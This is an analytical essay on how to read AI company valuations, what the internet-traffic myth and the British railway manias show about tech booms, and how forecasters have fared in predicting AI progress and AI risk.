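The price of an AI company in late 2026 is even harder to interpret than a one-day fall because it combines several beliefs in one number. Ignoring interest and risk, and assuming a failed company is worth nothing, a share is worth $100 if it will certainly be worth $100 later, if it has a 50% chance of being worth $200, or if it has a 10% chance of being worth $1,000. A buyer in the last case thinks the company will probably fail, so the price alone doesn't prove that investors believe in an AI transformation.

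The return that investors require is also unknown. In the dividend formula, a share costs 50 times its next dividend whenever the required return is 2 percentage points above expected growth. Investors who expect 6% growth and require an 8% return will therefore pay the same as those who expect 4% and require 6%. Wang and Chen point out that any test of whether a price is too high is therefore also a test of the model used to value the company.

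Nvidia's valuation doesn't rest on distant promises alone. Wang and Chen cite its sales of $81.6 billion in a single quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centres. They also cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI companies' yearly capital spending rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. It is still uncertain whether customers will pay enough to justify that spending. A single figure for the whole sector would also hide differences between its segments. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution, but that some segments, such as highly valued private laboratories and application companies with thin profits, look like bubbles.

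Option prices contain more information about investors' expectations than share prices do. An option to buy a share at twice its current price is worth much more if investors see a 10% chance of a tenfold gain than if they expect steady growth. Comparing options with different exercise prices therefore gives an estimate of the range of outcomes that investors consider possible, although the estimate reflects their dislike of risk as well as the probabilities they assign.

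Share prices are least useful for judging what AI will do to workers, the question that made the Citrini memo famous. Shareholders can gain whether profits come from new products or from cutting staff. In the memo, the first layoffs raise profit margins, and share prices climb until October 2026. High prices for AI companies in late 2026 would therefore be consistent with both the memo and the view that AI will make almost everyone richer.

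## What earlier technology booms show

Investors may wait years to learn which account of AI is right, but we already know how earlier booms turned out. So we can check whether people who believed a mistaken story ignored better evidence or had none.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

*The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues), a US Department of Commerce report from April 1998, stated that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". On the same page, it warned that reliable economy-wide statistics were hard to find. Later in the report, it credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's long-distance lines, and cited a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi.

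Inktomi's data ended in 1996, according to *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999), by Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs. Traffic had grown about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, doubling roughly every 110 days, so the claim was nearly right for those two years. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic had doubled about once a year before the spurt and returned to that rate in 1997, which the data did not cover.

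The difference between these rates grows enormous within a few years, as the table shows.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 17 million-fold |
| 100 days | 12.6-fold | 4 million-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 260,000-fold |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 64-fold |
| Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic | Varied | 1,200- to 2,100-fold |

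The government's name helped the claim spread. The news agency AP reported the doubling as something "the government said". A month later The Newtown Bee, a local paper in Connecticut, quoted it first among the report's lines and remarked that this "one-liner stuck" (*INTERNET INFO FOR REAL PEOPLE*, 1998). In 2000 Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. The same year James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and took this as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. Odlyzko collected these statements in *Internet growth* and found no hard data behind any of them. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days. Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet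 growth myths* that the exchange's own published statistics showed a doubling time roughly twice as long.

### Capacity and traffic

Some of the confusion came from mixing up internet traffic with network capacity. Inktomi had credited the estimate to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, but Odlyzko (2010) concluded that nearly all of UUNET's claims between 1998 and 2000 seemed to be about the capacity of its own network.

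O'Dell explained the difference in a November 2000 email, which Soo (2000) forwarded to a mailing list for network operators. O'Dell measured traffic as the data entering the network each second, and capacity as the data its lines could carry each second multiplied by their length. He wrote that for UUNET's traffic to double every year, its capacity had to double about every four months, because any computer might send data to any other. Connecting every pair of cities takes 45 lines for 10 cities, for example, and 190 for 20.

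UUNET's slides showed its US capacity growing about sevenfold a year between mid-1997 and mid-1999, or doubling every 130 days. The famous figure was therefore roughly true of one company's capacity but badly wrong for internet traffic as a whole. UUNET's managers did not always distinguish capacity from traffic. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, quotes its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, as saying in September 2000 that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase.

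### What people could have known

Good data on internet traffic were public until the end of 1994, while the US National Science Foundation funded the backbone. Private carriers then took over and mostly kept their figures to themselves. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, thought it took five years for sales of hardware and bandwidth to reveal the true growth rate.

Outsiders could still test the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko added up the traffic through the public points where networks exchanged data, and found that it had risen from about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996 to about 1,200 in December 1997. Doubling every 100 days would have taken it to nearly 20,000. They couldn't tell how much traffic bypassed these points, so the comparison isn't exact, but an error large enough to make the claim true is hard to imagine.

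By 2000, simple arithmetic was enough to refute the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so since 1994, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

Many engineers knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the network operators' mailing list what they had believed at the time, and Lee (2010) quoted his summary of the answers in a reply. People who had joined the industry late, or who worked for small providers, often took the claim seriously. Some had watched their own company's traffic grow 30-fold in a year and assumed this was normal. Veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, because they could see how much traffic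 other networks sent them and how much equipment suppliers were delivering.

The veterans kept quiet in public. Some felt loyalty to colleagues in a small profession, and others found the claim useful when asking for bigger budgets. Executives at Genuity, a large provider, feared that reporting slower growth would make people think the company was losing customers. In late 2000, AT&T's internet managers were still telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. When Odlyzko convinced them that it was only doubling, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was rising.

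Whether an investor ignored evidence depends on the year. An investor in April 1998 had a government report and several confident executives to rely on, and could not easily have known that these sources were repeating one company's estimate. Coffman and Odlyzko published their figures that October. By late 2000, when Crowe spoke, a joint study by the bank J.P. Morgan and the consultancy McKinsey had also put growth close to 100% a year. Anyone who still relied on the claim was overlooking good public evidence, though that evidence had received far less publicity.

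### The fibre built for the traffic

Companies laid fibre for far more data than arrived. Forecasting total demand also required knowing how small the internet still was. At the end of 1997, it accounted for only a tenth of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. The table projects four years ahead from Coffman and Odlyzko's shares and growth rates for that year.

| Type of network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at the end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
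|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

These rates imply that total demand grew fourfold. Odlyzko later estimated that demand had actually grown by the same amount, though he may have used similar rates. If the tenth of demand that came from the internet had instead doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

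Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, US companies increased their long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment raised each strand's capacity 100-fold, so potential capacity grew 500-fold. That was far too little for the demand Crowe described, but over 100 times more growth than real demand required. Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001) dates the telecoms crash of 2000 to when investors realised this. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the US and $50 billion elsewhere.

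The claim was only one cause of that waste. Without the 100-fold improvement in equipment, a fivefold increase in fibre would have been about right for a fourfold increase in demand. Some investors may also have bought telecoms shares as a reasonable gamble, without believing the claim.

### The British railway manias

In the 1840s British investors had more public evidence about railways than Americans later had about internet traffic. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that trustworthy measures of demand showed there would be too few passengers and goods to produce the profits investors expected. Parliament, whose approval the companies needed, authorised 91 miles of new line in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. The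 novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares originally priced at £50, which rose as high as £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

Railway promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate how much business a line would attract. In one account from the period, a traffic taker counted the sheep at a fair in Wiltshire, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, and then doubled or trebled the total to allow for "development". He concluded that sheep alone would earn the railway a 15% return. The account may be exaggerated.

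Prominent critics, including The Times and The Economist, warned against the railway boom of the 1840s as it happened. They had little effect, partly because investors remembered the railway mania of the 1830s, which was about half as large and had also ended in a crash. A few years after that crash, the lines were doing well, and people decided that the mania had collapsed too soon. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes it as a wildly speculative boom that made money for its investors. People buying shares in 1845 had therefore seen the sceptics proved wrong within the past decade. This was real but weak evidence about the new lines, because the railways of the 1830s had already connected many of the largest cities.

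Some economic historians dispute that the 1840s railway boom was a bubble, and have found that dividends, growth and risk explain share prices throughout the period. Odlyzko (2016) acknowledges that the builders knew little about how far the technology would improve or how much demand to expect, and that few people at the time held the correct view. The evidence existed, but an ordinary investor would have struggled to distinguish it from the confident estimates around it.

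People often defend the AI boom by pointing out that Britain's railway bubble left the country with railways. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put this argument to Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles, who were less enthusiastic about it.

### Comparing technologies with and without bubbles

Railways and fibre are famous partly because so many investors lost money on them. Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid this selection bias in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) by studying 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, chosen for their economic importance whether or not a bubble followed. They argue that four factors make a bubble more likely.

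| Factor | What they looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Whether anyone knew how businesses would profit from the technology, and which ones | In the early 1920s nobody knew if the money in radio lay in broadcasting, sets or equipment |
| "Pure plays" | Companies whose fortunes depended on the technology and whose shares people could buy | Tesla is a purer bet on electric cars than General Motors |
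| Narratives | Stories in the press of the time, and events that drew beliefs together | 127 aviation companies sold shares after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic |
| Novice investors | How many households owned shares, how many months' wages an average share cost, and changes that made trading easier | Low commissions and fortnightly settlement in Victorian London |

They measured speculation separately with an index of "frothiness". Radio had a clear boom and bust, while television and the telephone had milder ones. Insulin had none, so a moving story was evidently not enough to cause a bubble. Insulin saved the lives of diabetic children and must have been one of the most moving stories of its time, but investors could not easily bet on it because the University of Toronto controlled the patents and licensed them to established drug companies.

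Electric street lighting is a closer comparison, because investors in two cities encountered the same technology within a few years. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, and newspapers marvelled. Wealthy locals who knew Brush financed his company and mostly held on to their shares. In London, where small companies could easily list and traders had two weeks to pay, electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, the company selling Brush's system in Britain lost £600,000 of its value in three days. Ease of trading is a good explanation of the difference, but the press coverage also differed. British journalists wrote about the investment opportunity as well as the light, so it is hard to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of easier trading.

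The main weakness of the study is that Goldfarb and Kirsch judged the narratives after they knew the outcomes. Suppose that 60% of technologies had a compelling story, whether or not they had a bubble. Researchers who know the outcomes might search harder in the bubble cases and find a story in 90% of them, but in only 40% of the others. A story would then appear 2.25 times as likely before a bubble, although the true rates were equal. Rising prices also generate press coverage, so the boom may have produced some of the stories.

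The definitions add to the problem, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many novices took part and they themselves could identify narratives. The link between bubbles and two of their four factors is therefore partly true by definition. This doesn't affect their findings about booms and busts in general. They also fixed their method before testing it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery, which limits how far they could adjust the theory to fit. Fixing the method can't remove hindsight, because everyone scoring the internet in 2019 knew about the dot-com crash. Zweig, who advised readers in May 1999 not to buy internet shares, insists in *From the Archives* that his reasons were not obvious then.

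To reduce the problem, researchers could score each technology using only newspapers from before its share prices rose, but they would still recognise radio and know how it turned out. Scoring a technology whose outcome nobody knows is a fairer test. In 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8 on the 0-to-8 scale that he and Kirsch use. That score implies that a crash is likely, but he didn't say when it would happen or how large it would be, so high share prices in late 2026 don't show that he was wrong. Goldfarb and Kirsch also report that some technologies with high scores never had a bubble. Nor would a crash mean that AI had failed, since radio and aviation both recovered from theirs.

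### The hype cycle as a story

The hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995, is the best-known account of technology booms, but it is itself a narrative with weak support. It describes a new technology rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing slowly to a plateau of productive use. The chart's vertical axis has no unit that an outsider could measure.

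Few technologies complete Gartner's hype cycle, according to researchers who have tracked them. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed the charts from 2000 to 2016 and counted more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared for only a single year. Just a handful went through the stages in roughly the expected order. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the pattern in Gartner's reports and found inconsistencies. The Economist estimated in 2024 that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

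These counts are also imperfect, because Gartner chooses which technologies to include, and one that vanishes from the chart may have failed, changed its name or become too ordinary to mention. But the full cycle is uncommon in all the estimates. If AI investment slumps, someone who relies on the hype cycle will expect a recovery, whereas by The Economist's figure the typical technology in that position has a 40% chance of one. AI may well do better than the typical technology, but predicting that it will requires evidence about AI itself.

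### Sceptical stories that outlived the evidence

After the dot-com crash, the popular mood turned quickly, and some people began to dismiss the internet as a fad like citizens' band radio, which truckers and hobbyists had used to chat in the 1970s. Odlyzko, who had spent years attacking exaggerated claims about the internet, warned in *The myth of Internet time* against too much pessimism. He estimated that US backbone traffic quadrupled between December 2000 and December 2002. Internet use kept growing at the rate it had shown since 1997, even though share prices had collapsed.

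Economists had made a similar mistake about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the remark became a standard reason for doubt. Margherio and colleagues still reported in 1998 that government data contained little direct evidence of gains outside the technology industry. The same year, Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. But US productivity growth had already accelerated around 1995, and in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to information technology. The doubters' argument fit the data available in 1987, but many kept repeating it after the data changed.

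A famous forecast about radiologists was wrong in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that US hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average. The New York Times also reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

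Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The explanation is partly fair, because reading scans is a minority of a radiologist's work, which also includes talking to patients and other doctors. Faster reading can also lead hospitals to order more scans. But his advice was about jobs, and a young doctor who followed it would have given up a well-paid career.

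People now often tell the story of radiologists as reassurance, but it has the same weakness as the story about cash machines and bank tellers. Nine years of growing employment is strong evidence against Hinton's timetable. It is much weaker evidence about radiology in 2040, because a hospital that expected to automate most of the work eventually would still have needed more staff in 2025. It is weaker still as evidence about occupations that consist almost entirely of reading and writing documents.

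### What famous failures can teach

People remember the traffic claim, the railway mania and Hinton's forecast because they ended badly, which limits what we can infer from them. Suppose 90 of every 100 new technologies attract an exciting story, and 20% crash whether or not they have one. Then 18 of the 20 that crash will have had an exciting story, so a history that covers only crashes will make stories look like the cause. A historian would also have to look at the 80 technologies that didn't crash, 72 of which had stories too, to see that the stories made no difference.

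The 100-day claim is a single case, but it shows that a false and easily checked number can guide investment for two years after researchers publish a better one, if the people with the best data have reasons to keep quiet. This is a reason to ask who holds unpublished figures on AI use and what they would gain or lose by releasing them. The case doesn't show how often false numbers last that long, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that engineers corrected quickly.

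Famous cases are also a poor guide to probabilities because the answer depends on which ones come to mind. An investor in 1845 who thought of the 1830s would have bought railway shares, while one in 1855 who thought of the 1840s would have avoided them. To estimate how likely an AI crash is, an investor would do better to start from all 58 of Goldfarb and Kirsch's innovations, including the ones nobody tells stories about, and then adjust for how AI differs.

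## How forecasters have done on AI

Skilled forecasters usually start from a broad set of past cases and then adjust. In a tournament, they also lose points when a vivid story makes their forecasts less accurate. If scoring keeps stories from displacing evidence, tournament forecasts of AI progress should have been too high about as often as too low, but they have usually been too low.

### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

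The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). They worked in teams and could win prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy.

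By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
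| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was two to four times as probable under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Together, the four results are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone that the specialists understood AI better, because the rapid improvement of large language models lay behind all four. If the results were independent, we could multiply their likelihood ratios and get about 65, which would be strong evidence.

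Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

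The researchers also compared people with two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public but beat neither formula. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

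Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both formulas, "no change" and "same trend", do well on those. Their success is weaker evidence for extending the trend line when the trend is steep, as with AI test scores, where the two formulas give very different answers.

### Enthusiasts forecasting 2025

If doubts about AI caused the low forecasts, people without those doubts should do better. One test of this is a survey by AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, which asked 421 people to forecast AI developments in 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

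Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Some rows of the table give two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the record.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
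| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

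The benchmark forecasts were good, and participants knew roughly how good they were. They could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and across the five benchmarks these ranges contained it 81% of the time on average. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because the median was too low before OpenAI announced o3 and too high afterwards, and the two errors partly cancelled.

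Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the answer, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters were more confident about AI than almost anyone, but their median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. Applying their multiple to the true total gives about $22 billion, which would still have been more than $8 billion too low.

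The forecast of public concern is the one in which an alarming story is most likely to have displaced the evidence. Some participants who gave high figures argued that job losses and safety fears would make the public pay attention, although less than 0.5% of Americans had named technology as the main problem in 2024. But Epoch AI suspects that many participants picked a round number such as 1% or 2% to mean "still small".

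### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 because a one-off survey can't show how people respond to new evidence. The panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). On average, these experts gave a 28% chance that slow progress would best describe 2030 and a 23% chance that rapid progress would. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* disputes whether the question's format produces real probabilities.

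The panel has since raised its estimate of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average rating from experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

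These are small changes for nine months of fast progress. The forecasters may be stubborn, but we would also expect small changes if AI's impact by 2040 depends mostly on how people adopt it, since new test scores are weak evidence about adoption.

The same survey covered METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two.

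The median expert forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies one doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only about 1.2 more doublings, but the median expert didn't expect AI to reach 8 hours until 2030, which implies roughly three years per doubling. The experts seem to have extended the recent trend for a few months and then assumed that progress would slow sharply. The medians come from separate questions, though, so few individuals may have held exactly this combination of views. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

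An earlier survey produced a similar error. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. A model had reached the score forecast for 2030 almost immediately, but the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the forecast was off by only two or three problems.

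### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

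On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). A computer has checked the proof. The 10% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

We can learn little about the panel's calibration from one miss, but the forecasters' reasons are more informative. Those who gave low estimates often pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. That is a rate of 4% a year. At that pace, the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

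The first two figures almost match the median expert's forecasts. The median forecast for this decade was therefore about what we would get if the problems were still solved at the old human pace, with AI playing a large part in each solution. Someone who thought AI would also speed up the work should have forecast a higher figure.

Experts who gave high estimates often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Their estimates proved more accurate, but a different company published the solution, so this is weak evidence that such announcements are reliable. These experts also cited AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics replied that gifted teenagers can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.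 The objection was reasonable, but the difference between the two kinds of problem turned out to be smaller for AI than for people.

Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules rather than the mathematics. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many forecasters thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. OpenAI has announced that it won't claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. If the question required an award, the median forecast for 2027 would probably score 0.01 instead of 0.81, even though AI would have achieved the same thing. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median of its 17 forecasts was December 2035.

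### Two explanations for the low forecasts

One explanation is that forecasters believed a story about slow change and gave it more weight than measured trends. The other is that they used sensible base rates, and AI turned out to be an unusual case. The rationales teams wrote during the 2022 tournament contain evidence for both.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes one team that traced its disagreements to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Those who took the long view noted that researchers had made optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and had often been wrong. Other teams cited the failed predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, or warned that nobody on the steep part of an S-shaped curve can tell where it will flatten.

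AI's long record of broken promises is a good reason to distrust the next promise, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a measured score will keep rising, because most of the old predictions weren't extrapolations of such scores. Forecasters who used that record to discount a trend were using the wrong base rate, and relying on something more like a narrative about overexcited technologists. The warning that trends follow S-curves is correct, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the curve will bend, so it justifies a wider range of forecasts rather than a lower one.

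The forecasts of spending on AI are easier to defend. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the actual cost had passed this by 2023. But one team had checked the best-known trend, which OpenAI published in 2018, and found that it implied a run costing at least $200 million by 2021. Training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Forecasters had good reason to discount the trend because it had already failed.

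The team's next step was less sound. Later research found that spending had been doubling about every six months, slower than OpenAI's estimate but still fast. At that pace, the $10 million that another team gave as the current cost would grow to about $160 million by late 2024. A forecast of $35 million implies a doubling every 14 months. Many forecasters found that one trend was exaggerated, then predicted far too little growth.

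Some mistakes fit neither explanation. When one team forecast the price of computing power, five of its eight members relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. The old revenue figure in AI Digest's survey had a similar effect. In a fast-moving field, starting from last year's number causes part of the error, however good the forecaster's reasoning is.

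The unusual-case explanation also weakens each time forecasters repeat the same error. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks later used in the 2022 tournament. They underestimated progress, and so did forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A forecaster could fairly call the first miss bad luck, but after several, the misses are past cases that belong in the base rate.

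However, the climate forecasts are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally assume change will be slow, since the same people expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture. AI Digest's participants assumed nearly the opposite about AI and still underestimated revenue by half. They came close on most benchmarks, which suggests that forecasters can learn to avoid the error. But people who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI more closely than most.

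Sound base rates and old data plausibly explain much of what went wrong in 2022. They explain the panel's 2026 forecasts less convincingly. The median expert that year allowed for one more fast doubling of the time horizon, followed by years of near-stagnation. The measured trend was well known by then, so the predicted slowdown had to come from a belief about how such trends end.

People who expect slow change may still be right about how AI spreads. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected fewer driverless taxi rides by 2027 than the typical expert did, because companies have to deal with regulations city by city. Test scores can't refute this view, but it shouldn't be applied to them, because they can rise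 without regulatory approval.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped to use accuracy on early questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero.

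The result makes sense given what each camp had predicted. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Suppose a worried participant and an unworried one both give AI a 20% chance of reaching a certain score on the MATH benchmark. Whether or not AI reaches it, they earn the same Brier score, and the likelihood ratio between their views is 1.

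Only a few of the 38 questions used to score accuracy were about AI, so a specialist who did well on questions about AI benchmarks could lose that advantage on questions about hydrogen. With so few results, a modest link between accuracy and views on risk could easily go unnoticed.

The 2025 survey gives an independent check. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can predict fast-rising scores and still think advanced AI is decades away if they consider the scores a poor measure of progress towards it.

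People who fear AI therefore can't dismiss the superforecasters' 0.38% because superforecasters underestimated the Olympiad result, and sceptics can't use superforecasters' record to dismiss the specialists' 3%. That record rests mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so. The long-run estimates were also shaky. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

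Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, did little to bring the two sides together. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the answer to a question will come too late to embarrass them. If so, scoring makes forecasters less susceptible to stories only on questions where they expect to be scored. A more charitable explanation is that both sides already knew the main arguments, so hearing them again gave them no new evidence and little reason to change their minds.

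Faster AI progress raises estimates of risk, but it resolves less of the dispute than either camp might expect. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures, thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and treats slow progress as the only alternative should put the risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). If new benchmark results persuade her that rapid progress is 40% likely, her estimate rises to only 5.2%. In 2022 the specialists' estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters', so most of that gap would remain.

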